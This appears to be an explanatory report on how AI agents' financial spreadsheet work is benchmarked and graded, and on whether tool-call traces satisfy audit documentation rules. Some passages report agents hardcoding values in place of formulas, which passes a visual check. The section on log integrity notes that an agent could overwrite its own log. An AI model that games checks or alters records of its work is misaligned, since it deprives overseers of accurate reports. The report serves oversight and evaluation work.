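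Voters can also miss serious faults. An LLM judge reviewed the losing workbooks and found that more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's had integrity failures, such as inputs that don't affect the results. A workbook like that can look fine until someone changes an assumption. The judge's labels are only a rough guide. In a sample of 50 workbooks, they included the main fault an expert had named 78% of the time, but labels picked at random would have included it about half the time, because the judge gave each losing workbook an average of about 3.5 of the seven possible labels.

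### Where finance experts disagree with the crowd

Kundurthy and colleagues then asked five people with experience in investment banking or private equity to rate 104 of the finance workbooks, the winner and loser of each of 52 votes. The experts didn't know which model had made a workbook or whether it had won. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on six criteria and overall, with 3 meaning acceptable.

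The average overall rating was 2.87, and only 23% of ratings were 4 or higher. The experts rated the formulas fairly well, at 3.34 on average, but gave color coding and formatting only 1.95. No model consistently followed the usual convention of blue, black and green text. This is quicker to fix than a broken formula, but until someone fixes it, a reviewer can't tell at a glance which numbers are assumptions.

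The experts preferred the crowd's winner in 22 of the 52 pairs and its loser in 17, and rated the other 13 pairs equal. Excluding ties, they agreed with the crowd 56.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

The experts didn't agree much with each other either, so their disagreement with the crowd doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary users can't judge financial models. Three experts rated the same 15 workbooks, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between 0.27 and 0.51, depending on the criterion. Only one expert rated each of the other 89 workbooks, so the result of many comparisons may have depended on which expert rated them. With several experts per workbook, agreement with the crowd could be higher or lower.

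### Comparing agents with professionals

In GDPval, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, professionals compared a model's work with the work of a person in their own occupation. The graders saw the request and the finished work but not who had made it. This matters because a grader who knows that an AI built a workbook may look harder for mistakes or forgive them more easily.

GDPval covers many occupations, but Yen and colleagues count only five tasks with financial spreadsheets. They also criticize it for relying on internal expert grading that outsiders can't inspect. GDPx, a newer benchmark, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark should cover the work where the best AI models will matter most, rather than fields picked for their share of the economy, as in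 GDPval. This is a reasonable way to choose tasks, but it doesn't replace a blind comparison with a professional's work.

Krumdick and colleagues made a similar comparison for financial models, but with a rubric. Professionals with two to five years' experience built ten models from the same instructions and rubric that the agents received:

| | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
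| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Tasks with a higher score than the professional | – | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 1.0 hour | 0.7 hours |

The two agents beat the professional almost equally often, but a manager would have had to start again on six of Claude's spreadsheet models and only two of GPT-5.4's. Win rates alone would not have shown this difference. The agents are so fast that even a draft needing ten hours of repair could save time, but one that someone has to rebuild saves very little.

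The professionals made different mistakes. Their formulas and links mostly worked, but some of their forecasts were too simple, such as one that kept a cost at a fixed percentage of sales without a good reason.

The six-point gap between the professionals and GPT-5.4 may partly reflect differences in grading. A finance expert graded the professionals' models, while trained data annotators graded the agents'. The annotators had finance degrees but little experience of building models from scratch. If the expert graded a few points more generously than the annotators, that would explain part of the gap, and the high correlations between graders don't rule this out. Having the same people grade all 30 models without knowing who had built them would have avoided the problem.

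### Grading an agent like an employee

Epoch AI, a research group, also tested agents on tasks its own employees do regularly, grading the work as it would grade a staff member's. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarized by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

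In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The graders here weren't finance experts, and research tasks may be harder or easier for an agent than monthly accounts. But a finance department could copy the method by giving an agent the files and instructions for last month's budget report and grading the result by the same rules as a new analyst's. The grade would reflect the firm's own definitions and house style, which a public benchmark can't account for. Blind grading would be difficult because staff would probably recognize which report didn't come from a colleague.

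### Who checks the reference solutions?

A benchmark that compares cells with a reference solution needs experts to get the reference right, but not to grade each attempt. *SpreadsheetBench 2* employed 20 finance professionals, who spent more than 1,500 hours on its 321 tasks. Each financial-modeling task took about four hours and each debugging task about five. Chart tasks took almost 16 hours each, perhaps because experts had to write and check a rubric for each chart.

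The two experts who checked each task first solved it using only the instructions and the starting workbook. They then compared their answers with the reference solution and checked both files for accidental errors. If they found a problem, the task went back for correction, and a senior expert settled any remaining disagreement.

This process caught a lot of problems. The team dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidate tasks, and 96 of the 321 it kept needed repairs first. In other words, about 44% of the tasks that finance professionals wrote had a problem that someone else had to find:

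(80 + 96) / 400 = 44%

MBABench's reference solutions for one competition, ModelOff, came from contestants rather than the organizers. A benchmark that doesn't independently check its reference solutions could easily mark an agent wrong for disagreeing with a faulty one.

Two experts may reach the same answer because they follow the same convention, as with the debt-to-equity ratio that counted only long-term borrowings, even when other answers are reasonable. Exact matching then marks an agent wrong for using a method another firm would accept, while an expert with a rubric could at least consider the alternative.

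### What a grade misses about months of use

The designs differ in what they can detect and what they cost:

| Design | Good at detecting | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric with an LLM judge (MBABench) | Fragile formulas and poor layout, even when the numbers are right | 700+ expert hours, then about $1,700 a round | The judge misses some faults |
| Votes between two workbooks (SpreadsheetArena) | Which workbook people like better | Thousands of votes | Both may be unusable, and looks count for a lot |
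| Professionals and agents on one rubric (Krumdick and colleagues) | How far an agent falls short of a person | 180+ hours to build ten models and 50+ to grade them | Few tasks |
| An employer's own standard (Epoch AI) | Whether the work is good enough for that employer | Staff time for every new model | The result may not apply elsewhere |
| Reference solutions (*SpreadsheetBench 2*) | Wrong values anywhere in the workbook | 1,500+ expert hours, then little | It can fail a valid alternative |

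A firm's own tasks and standards are probably its best guide to choosing an agent, even if it can grade only ten or twenty workbooks. Using a public rubric first takes less work and can narrow the choice. Votes are the least useful for finance, since a workbook can win votes with inputs that don't affect its results.

All these designs grade a workbook once, soon after a person or an agent builds it, but a company may use the same workbook for years. Someone adds new figures each month, and sometimes a tax rate changes or a colleague who has never seen the file takes it over. The sales total that ignores a fourth salesperson causes no harm until the firm hires one, and by then nobody may remember that an agent wrote the formula.

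Rubric criteria about ranges and typed numbers are meant to predict such problems, but none of these studies checked whether workbooks with better grades lasted longer. Experts also find it hardest to agree on whether a model is easy to verify and maintain. Krumdick and colleagues' graders disagreed about this, but rarely about whether a number was right.

A firm could test this more directly by taking several workbooks built by agents and several built by analysts, removing the builders' names, and asking other employees to make six monthly updates to each. The hours they spend and the errors they introduce would show how easily and reliably each workbook can be updated, without anyone having to agree on what counts as good design.

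## Why did reviewers pass 38% of the same workflows in one study and 95% in another?

Both studies used the 172 FINCH workflows, but with different models, harnesses and graders. The harness probably explains much of the gap, and the newer model some of it. Differences in grading could also explain much of it, but no one has published a test in which both groups of graders grade the same workbooks.

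### What FINCH asks an agent to do

Dong and colleagues built FINCH from files that people had used at work. The main source is Enron, the energy company whose emails and spreadsheets became public after it collapsed in 2001. Other files come from investment firms, the World Bank, and the British and Canadian governments.

The researchers collected workflows in three ways. GPT-5 searched Enron's emails for messages that stated a business goal and referred to an attached spreadsheet. It also compared successive versions of the same workbook to infer what someone had been trying to do. For the rest, experts wrote tasks around finished spreadsheets and reports. People checked and rewrote GPT-5's suggestions, and at least two of them validated each workflow.

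A workflow contains one or more tasks. One workflow is to create two charts on each of three sheets, showing how a set of energy contracts covers monthly demand and at what cost. Another is to translate a French report into English with all its tables intact. The median workflow spans 15,000 cells, and more than 90% of workflows involve several sheets.

To grade an agent, people opened the input, the reference solution and the agent's file side by side. They passed the work only if the agent had followed the instruction without critical errors, omissions or unintended changes. The file didn't have to match the reference cell for cell, because there can be several good ways to lay out a table or summarize a report.

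GPT-5.1 Pro, working in ChatGPT, passed 66 of the 172 workflows, or 38.4%. It did much worse when a workflow contained more tasks:

| Tasks in the workflow | Workflows | Passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% | 13.1 minutes |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% | 17.4 minutes |
| 3 | 33 | 33.3% | 18.7 minutes |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% | 17.4 minutes |

Dong and colleagues conclude that long workflows are a key bottleneck because errors build up from one step to the next. That is plausible, but web search may also explain the result in the last row. Most of that row's 18 workflows involve searching the web, and GPT-5.1 Pro passed only one of the 11 web-search workflows in the whole benchmark.

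### The 95% result

In March 2026, Gulati and colleagues reported that BRTR passed 164 of the same 172 workflows (95.3%) with Claude Opus 4.6 and 163 with GPT-5.2.

Chance can't explain the gap between the studies. If the 172 workflows were a random sample of similar work, the 95% intervals (calculated here by Wilson's method, which suits shares close to 100%) would be:

GPT-5.1 Pro: about 31% to 46%

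BRTR with Claude Opus 4.6: about 91% to 98%

The intervals are far apart, and at least 98 workflows must have gone from a fail in the first study to a pass in the second. But the intervals account only for chance in which workflows are in the benchmark, not for one group of graders being more lenient than the other.

The BRTR paper also gives inconsistent failure counts. It reports eight failures in the main results, which fits 164 passes, but later describes a 50-workflow subset as including "all six tasks" that BRTR failed. BRTR's 88% pass rate on that subset also implies six failures. Two of the eight may have been left out by mistake, or two verdicts may have changed. Either way, the difference is only about one percentage point on the full benchmark.

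### How much a newer model explains

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so its results show what happens when the model stays the same:

| How Sonnet 4.5 worked | Who graded it | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote one script, with no second attempt | Dong and colleagues' LLM judge | 20.3% |
| Claude app | Dong and colleagues' LLM judge | 29.1% |
| Claude app | Dong and colleagues' human graders | 25.0% |
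| BRTR | Gulati and colleagues' human graders | 87.2% |

The last two rows differ by 62 points, slightly more than the 57 points between GPT-5.1 Pro and BRTR with Opus 4.6. So a gap this large can appear without a newer model.

A newer model helps. Within BRTR, Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by eight points, although Sonnet's high score left little room for a bigger lead. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* reports a lead of more than 23 points on the company's own test of about 50 finance jobs. Even a 23-point lead would account for less than half of the 57-point gap between the studies.

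One result makes the model look more important. Gulati and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 without BRTR's search tools or planner, and it passed 63%, 25 points more than GPT-5.1 Pro in ChatGPT, a finished product with its own tools.

This baseline probably made several model calls per workflow, although the paper's results table calls it a "single-call" agent. In the ablation tests, it opened the Excel files and read ranges from them, using a median of 438,000 tokens per workflow, more than twice the 200,000-token context window. In Dong and colleagues' single-call tests, each model saw the workbook once and wrote one script, and a script that crashed counted as a failure. The 63% therefore reflects a newer model, a looser setup and different graders.

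### How much the harness explains

The best evidence for the harness comes from the two strong models that Gulati and colleagues ran both with and without BRTR:

| Model | Without BRTR | With BRTR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 95% | 32 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 95% | 49 points |

Within each row, the model is the same and the graders apparently are too. The ablation tests and Yen and colleagues' comparison of harnesses support the same conclusion.

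The BRTR paper also reports gains of 67 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 46 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but those comparisons aren't fair because Dong and colleagues' LLM judge scored the versions without BRTR, while Gulati and colleagues' human graders scored the versions with it. Part of the 67 points may therefore come from the difference in grading.

Sonnet 4.5 also allows a rough estimate of how much the harness leaves unexplained. Suppose BRTR improved on the Claude app by as much as it improved on the plain baselines:

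With GPT-5.2's gain: 87 − (25 + 49) = 13 points left over

With Opus 4.6's gain: 87 − (25 + 32) = 30 points left over

The graders could account for those 13 to 30 points. Their share could be higher, because the Claude app already lets the model use tools and correct itself, so BRTR should have less to add. It could also be lower, because a weaker model such as Sonnet 4.5 may gain more from a good harness than a stronger one. The estimate shows only that the graders could have made a large difference.

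### Who graded, and by what rule

Two of Dong and colleagues' five annotators had backgrounds in both finance and computer science, and the other three had backgrounds in computer science. Gulati and colleagues say their evaluators had hands-on experience with company finance and accounting data. It isn't obvious which group would be stricter. An accountant might notice a wrong accounting treatment that a programmer would miss, but might also forgive a difference that has no practical effect.

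The two groups also seem to have applied different rules. Gulati and colleagues define a correct answer as one that means the same as the reference answer. This works well for a question such as "What was the operating income?" For an edited workbook, it leaves unclear whether the agent passes if it gets the requested figures right but also changes a formula elsewhere. Dong and colleagues explicitly fail work with unintended changes.

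Neither paper reports that its graders worked blind, so the graders may have known which system produced each file. The papers also don't report how often two graders agreed on an agent's work, which makes it hard to know how much a pass rate depends on who did the grading.

BRTR's graders did reject some workflows. They passed only 73% when BRTR ran on Gemini 3 Pro and 12% when it ran on LLaMA 4 Maverick. But LLaMA usually failed to produce even a valid plan, and anyone could recognize a missing or empty result. It would be harder for the graders to catch one wrong figure in a complete, tidy workbook.

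### About a minute per verdict

Gulati and colleagues spent "over 200" person-hours on human evaluation. The paper doesn't break this down, but its tables show roughly how many verdicts the graders had to give. In this calculation, a "system" is one model used with one method, and the count leaves out the two FINCH baselines that came from Dong and colleagues:

| Test | Systems | Items per system | Verdicts |
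|---|---|---|---|
| FRTR-Bench | 29 | 159 | 4,611 |
| SpreadsheetLLM questions | 20 | 298 | 5,960 |
| FINCH | 8 | 172 | 1,376 |
| Total | | | 11,947 |

If the total was close to 200 hours, the average was about a minute per verdict:

200 × 60 / 11,947 ≈ 1.0 minute

This sounds worse than it is. Almost nine in ten of the verdicts were on questions, many with short answers, and a grader can compare two numbers in seconds. If each of those took 30 seconds, about 112 hours would be left for FINCH, or nearly five minutes per workflow. Even if the short answers took no time at all, the graders would have had less than nine minutes per workflow:

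200 × 60 / 1,376 ≈ 8.7 minutes

Nine minutes may be enough to check a chart or a handful of changed cells, but it is very little time for a workbook with thousands of formulas. Krumdick and colleagues' graders, who had a much longer list of criteria, needed more than two and a half hours to grade each financial model.

This doesn't prove that BRTR's graders were careless. They may have spent well over 200 hours in total, and an LLM had already screened the answers. Dong and colleagues don't report how long their own graders took, so those graders may have been just as quick.

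### What LLM pre-screening can do to a score

In Gulati and colleagues' study, an LLM screened the answers first and human graders made the final decisions. The researchers don't explain what the graders saw of the LLM's screening, or whether they checked the answers it passed as carefully as those it failed.

Dong and colleagues' results show why this matters. They had both people and an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, grade Sonnet 4.5's work in the Claude app. The approximate counts, worked out from the percentages in Dong and colleagues' April 2026 version, are:

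| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge passed it | 38 | 12 |
| LLM judge failed it | 5 | 117 |

The judge agreed with people on about 90% of the workflows, which sounds good. But it passed 50 workflows, and people failed about 12 of those. Suppose the graders had accepted all the judge's passes and rechecked only its fails. They would have rescued the five good workflows in the bottom row but kept the 12 bad ones:

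(50 + 5) / 172 = 32%

Sonnet 4.5's score would have risen from 25% to 32% without any change in its work. Even a grader who looks at every file could be influenced by seeing that the LLM had passed it. Reviewers in the earlier trace experiments similarly accepted answers that looked well checked.

The judge and people can also pass similar numbers of workflows while disagreeing about which ones should pass. For GPT-5.1 Pro, the judge passed 72 workflows and people passed 66, but they disagreed on about 31. The totals were close because mistakes in one direction canceled out most of those in the other.

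Still, pre-screening alone is unlikely to have turned a 38% into a 95%. To do that, the LLM would have had to pass about 92% of the bad workflows, and people would have had to accept all of those passes:

(95.3 − 38.4) / (100 − 38.4) ≈ 92%

Dong and colleagues' judge passed about 9% of Sonnet 4.5's bad workflows (12 of 129) and roughly 17% of GPT-5.1 Pro's, perhaps because a better agent's mistakes are harder to see. At either rate, a judge would have wrongly passed only one or two of BRTR's failures. Pre-screening would matter more if the judge was much more lenient, or if its verdicts made people less careful in general.

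### Mistakes that people miss

Pre-screening can also make grading stricter. Dong and colleagues found cases where the LLM judge was right and the human graders were wrong. In some of these, the agent had replaced formulas with hardcoded values, which are easy to miss when comparing two files on a screen.

The LLM judge can more easily detect that a formula has been replaced by a number because it doesn't rely on the displayed sheet alone. When an agent has edited an existing workbook, the software lists every change from the input to the reference solution and every change from the input to the agent's file. It gives the judge both lists, along with screenshots and a short extract of the original sheets. The second list includes the replaced formula even if the value is the same.

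Dong and colleagues still use the human verdicts as their standard, and they don't report how many such cases they found. Some of GPT-5.1 Pro's 66 passing workflows may therefore contain typed numbers where formulas should be, and so may some of BRTR's 164, particularly if the graders had only a few minutes for each. A careful regrading might lower both scores.

### What BRTR's 99% adds

BRTR's highest score comes from FRTR-Bench, where it answered 157 of 159 questions correctly (99%) with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is a test of finding and combining information in large workbooks, which is easier to grade than FINCH and also seems to be easier to do:

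| Model in BRTR | FRTR-Bench | FINCH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 87% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 67% | 12% |

The clearest example is Gemini 3 Pro, which missed only two questions but failed more than a quarter of the workflows. A near-perfect score for answering questions is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent builds or edits a workbook.

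The 99% isn't an independent result either. The same four PricewaterhouseCoopers researchers, including Gulati and Sarguroh, created BRTR and the benchmark, FRTR-Bench, which they introduced in January 2026. They used FRTR-Bench to choose BRTR's embedding model and to test the finished system. This may have raised the score a little, though a good embedding model would probably help on other workbooks too.

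The comparison with Claude for Excel also needs some care. With Opus 4.6, the add-in scored 84% to BRTR's 98%. But the version they tested couldn't read images embedded in a workbook, and 23 of the 159 questions depend on one. If it got all 23 wrong, it must have answered about 98% of the others correctly:

0.84 × 159 / (159 − 23) ≈ 98%

On that assumption, BRTR led almost entirely because it could read images. If the add-in answered a few image questions correctly, perhaps from captions, its score on the other questions would be somewhat lower.

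### Has anyone repeated the test?

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of BRTR on FINCH. The FINCH dataset is public, but other researchers would also need BRTR or its output files to try.

The newer FINCH results don't settle the question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43.0% in the Claude app, but only the LLM judge graded it. Dong and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 20 workflows but didn't publish a pass rate, which would have been the first FINCH score for that model from a group other than Gulati and colleagues.

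Results on other benchmarks give reason to doubt that 95% is the success rate for finance work in general. Opus 4.6 got only about 35% of whole tasks right on *SpreadsheetBench 2*. On the Snorkel AI leaderboard for MBABench-2.0, OpenAI's much newer Astra model leads with 15.8%, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.1, has 7.9%. These benchmarks use different tasks and rules, so their scores don't contradict BRTR's. They are more relevant than the 95% to a firm that needs new financial models built to a strict standard, while FINCH may be more relevant to a firm that mostly updates existing workbooks.

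Regrading would be the easiest way to find out how much of the gap comes from the graders. Dong and colleagues could grade 50 of the workbooks that Sonnet 4.5 produced in BRTR, mixed with 50 from the Claude app, without knowing which were which. If they passed about 87% of the BRTR workbooks, the improvement would be real by their standard too. If they passed only 60%, Gulati and colleagues' graders were probably more lenient. With 50 workbooks, the margin of error would be about nine points at a pass rate of 87%, small enough to tell those two results apart.

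## Would a tool-call trace satisfy accounting and record-keeping rules?

A tool-call trace wouldn't be enough on its own. It can supply much of the record of what an agent did, but an auditor also has to document judgments, conclusions and reviews. Company finance teams follow different rules from auditors, so the requirements depend on which of them used the agent.

### Whose records are they?

Standards on audit documentation govern the file kept by an external auditor, the outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on a company's financial statements. The company itself needs accounting records and internal controls, such as a manager's approval of an entry. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, states in *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013) that the auditor's file is no substitute for the company's accounting records.

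In this invented example, customers owe a company $58 million, and its finance team has to estimate how much they will never pay. An agent sorts the bills by age and applies a loss rate to each group, with amounts in $ million:

Recent bills: 50.0 × 2% = 1.0

Overdue bills: 8.0 × 40% = 3.2

Expected loss: 1.0 + 3.2 = 4.2

If the company's agent did the spreadsheet work, the trace is a company record, and the auditor has to test the information behind it before relying on it. If the auditor's agent did the work as a check, the trace can go into the audit file as a record of what the auditor did.

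The company may also require a manager to approve the $4.2 million. An auditor testing that control needs evidence of the approval. A trace that ends when the agent writes 4.2 into the workbook doesn't contain that evidence.

### The test of the experienced stranger

Audits of US public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The amended version of its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, takes effect on December 15, 2026. Under the standard, the audit file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures, their results, the evidence and the conclusions. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. "Experienced" means the auditor understands auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues.

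ISA 230, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains nearly the same test. National bodies publish their own versions, including IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023) in Ireland and HKICPA's *HKSA 230 Audit Documentation* in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong version explicitly includes the significant professional judgments behind the conclusions.

In the example, the important judgment is the 40% loss rate. A trace would show which cell the agent took it from, or that the agent typed it in. The stranger also needs to know why 40% was reasonable, perhaps because the company failed to collect about that share of its overdue bills over the past five years. Someone has to write down that reason and the evidence for it.

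An agent's final message can't replace the record of its work either. The PCAOB explains in its background to AS 1215 that steps in an audit plan need supporting documents even when they have been completed and initialed. An agent's reply that "All balances reconciled" is much like those initials, so it also needs support, and the trace could be part of that support.

Asking the agent months later to explain its reasons wouldn't help much. Under both standards, an auditor's oral explanation can clarify the written record but can't replace it. An agent's later explanation deserves even less weight, because a new session may have no access to the original run.

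### How much of the trace belongs in the file?

A full trace could fail the stranger test because it is hard to follow. The PCAOB requires documentation with a clear link to the significant findings. Under the FRC text, auditors needn't document every matter they considered, or keep superseded drafts and notes of incomplete thinking. A short memo linking the $4.2 million to the five or six calls behind it would be more useful than a 37-call log with no guide.

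But the auditor can't keep only the calls that support the answer. Under AS 1215, the file must include any information the auditor has identified that relates to a significant finding and contradicts the final conclusion. Suppose one search returned an email saying that a customer who owed $2 million was close to bankruptcy. If the auditor identified this as relevant and still accepted the $4.2 million, the file must include the email and the work done in response.

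A practical solution is to archive the full trace with a memo that explains the work. A reviewer can then check the memo against the trace for omissions.

### Recalculation, reperformance and replay

*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, distinguishes recalculation from reperformance. Recalculation means checking mathematical accuracy, while reperformance means independently carrying out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed.

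Suppose the agent mistakenly put $3 million of overdue bills in the recent group. Recalculating from its two totals would still give $4.2 million. An auditor who went back to the customer ledger and sorted the bills again would get a different result:

47.0 × 2% + 11.0 × 40% = 5.34

Replaying the agent's tool calls would repeat the faulty sort and return 4.2 again, so replay doesn't count as an independent execution of the procedure. The definition refers to work by "company personnel", so it doesn't directly address procedures that an agent performed first. An auditor could sensibly apply it to an agent's work too, since the reason for independence doesn't depend on who or what made the mistake.

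Rerunning the whole agent is an even less reliable check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment that reran finance agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The strongest models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs but were only 20% to 42% accurate, so an auditor could get the same wrong answer every time.

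### The new rules on electronic evidence

The PCAOB amended AS 1105 in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyze electronic information in an audit. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for companies that report by calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first they affect.

According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the proposed amendments don't address matters specific to artificial intelligence. Under the notice, spreadsheet software isn't automatically an audit tool, but a workbook becomes one if someone builds it to examine, sort or filter audit evidence. An auditor's workbook for sorting bills by age would probably qualify, whether a person or an agent built it.

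When auditors use information the company produced, the PCAOB expects them to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over it. They must also evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough. A trace may show that the agent read every row in the ledger, but not that the ledger contains every bill.

A separate paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information the company received from others, such as a file of customer payments from its bank. The auditor has to understand where the file came from and what the company did to it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over receiving and processing it. If an agent deleted 12 duplicate payments, its trace would show the deletion, but not that an employee had changed a payment date before the agent opened the file.

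The amount of testing depends on risk. In a September 2025 policy statement, the PCAOB (2025) describes the requirements as principles-based and scalable. According to the statement, as quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), a US industry group, the board won't object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable.

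Under these rules, more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality, so a trace showing 20 searches of an incomplete ledger is no better than a trace showing one. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. In the example, a customer's letter confirming what it owes would support that bill more strongly than any number of reads from the company's workbook.

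### What the log supplies and what a person adds

The table sets a good trace against the main documentation requirements, for an auditor whose own agent checked the $4.2 million:

| Requirement | What a trace can supply | What a person must add |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work, and when | The agent, the user account and the time of each call, if the harness logs them | The team member responsible for the work |
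| Source data | The file, sheet and range that the agent read | Evidence that the ledger is complete and accurate |
| Procedure | The searches, scripts and formulas | Why this procedure fits the risk |
| Result | The values that each call returned | What they mean for the financial statements |
| Judgment | The 40% rate as the agent entered it | Why 40% is reasonable |
| Contradicting evidence | Any warning that a search returned | How the auditor dealt with it |
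| Review | Nothing, unless the reviewer signs off in the same system | The reviewer's name, the date and the work reviewed |
| Retention | Files that someone can archive | A decision to archive them in time and protect them |

Even the first row isn't automatic. The trace entries in BRTR's published algorithm, for example, have no time or user name.

AS 1215 refers to the "person or persons" who reviewed the work, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't seem to meet the standard's review requirement. The human reviewer doesn't have to sign every tool call. Under the FRC text, the file has to show who reviewed which work and when, but each working paper doesn't need its own sign-off.

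A reviewer's signature doesn't show how carefully they checked the agent's work. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how long reviewers take to approve an agent's actions and how often they edit or reject them. They also suggest inserting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice, with software blocking these proposals before they can do harm. The results would give a firm some evidence about automation bias among its staff.

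Retention is the easiest requirement to miss, because a log can vanish under a software company's default settings. The PCAOB requires auditors to assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. For audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the 14-day limit applies to firms of every size. If an auditor released a report on February 26, 2027, the dates would be:

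Final file complete by: March 12, 2027

Keep until at least: February 26, 2034

After the file is complete, the auditor may add to it but not delete anything. Each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. A trace stored only in a chat product that deletes it after six months would be gone long before an inspector asked for it.

### What makes a log trustworthy

A log is stronger evidence when the harness writes it, but only if the agent can't edit it afterward. An agent with command-line access and permission to change files could accidentally or deliberately overwrite a log in its own working folder. Ren and colleagues treat a record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, no matter how detailed it is.

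People can alter records too. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) summarizes an April 2016 PCAOB staff alert about auditors improperly changing documentation in connection with inspections and investigations. So the reviewers, administrators and engineers who work with an agent shouldn't be able to change its log unnoticed either.

A firm can use hashes to make changes to a log visible. A hash is a short code computed from a file or text, and even a tiny change to the contents produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one and someone changes entry 3, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 4. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every later hash, so the firm has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it.

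Ren and colleagues explain that under SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokerage firms that keep electronic records must either use storage that allows each record to be written only once or keep an audit trail that can recreate anything someone changes or deletes.

Both methods protect the log from later changes, not from the agent's own mistakes, such as reading last year's ledger.

The log also needs the material that gives its entries meaning. For the $4.2 million, a firm would want to save:

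- the workbook and ledger as they were before the run, and the workbook as the agent left it
- the exact model version, its settings and its instructions
- the version of the harness and its tools
- the results of each call, including any images and search results

A hash of the workbook can prove that a copy matches the original, but it can't recreate a lost copy. The model version matters because AI companies sometimes update hosted models without telling customers. If a rerun gives $5.34 million instead of $4.2 million, the reviewer needs to know whether the model, the harness or the data changed.

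### How a trace ranks as evidence

Ren and colleagues' survey of agents that trade securities ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: the agent's own explanation; internal records, including tool-call logs; reperformance and stress tests; inspection of the model's internals; and confirmation from outside sources such as a broker. The ranking is useful here, but because the survey is about trading, its findings don't measure how well spreadsheet products keep records.

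The paper illustrates the difference with a fictional trade in which the agent's records contain purchases of 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because one order was only partly filled. Similarly, a spreadsheet agent's log could show a $300,000 payment that the bank statement lists as $280,000.

The order of the middle levels is less convincing for spreadsheets. Adding a column again gives better evidence of whether it totals $58 million than studying the model's internals does.

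To reconstruct a trading decision, a reviewer needs the timestamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intent behind the order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study in the survey recorded more than three of these five, and an auditor would probably ask for the missing items. The counts are provisional because one person coded the studies, often from summaries.

Ren and colleagues propose an AI auditor to help with the volume of records. Ordinary software would store the records, replay decisions and compare the agent's figures with outside sources. The AI auditor would have read-only access to all this and would have to cite the records behind every finding. It would also use a model from a different family than the agent's, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. A person would make the final decision.

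The design prevents an AI auditor from altering the evidence, but the auditor can still misread it or miss a record. The researchers haven't tested the design, but they suggest planting known faults and checking whether the AI auditor finds any that ordinary software misses.

For the agent itself, they point to the assurance levels that Hsu and colleagues set out in a working draft. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, a US bank regulator. The levels describe how well someone has tested a particular setup:

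| Level | Who tested it | What the firm can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Nobody | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| Validated | The firm itself | No critical control failed in its tests |
| Verified | A qualified independent assessor | The same, with independent testing |

The firm assigns separate levels to how independently the agent works, where it operates, what it may do and which controls contain it. The overall level is the lowest of the four, so an agent with three verified parts and one asserted part counts as asserted.

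New tools, wider access or a new model version can invalidate a verification result, so a firm that had its agent verified in March might need new tests after an update in April. Even a current profile is only evidence about the agent's setup, so a reviewer still has to check the $4.2 million.

### What regulators require now

Regulators haven't agreed on how to treat agents. The table is based on the texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed, except for the PCAOB row:

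| Rule or guidance | Who or what it covers | Position on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, AS 1105 amendments, for fiscal years from December 15, 2025 | Audits under PCAOB standards | No rules specific to AI |
| US bank regulators' model risk guidance, April 2026 | Models at banks | Leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope |
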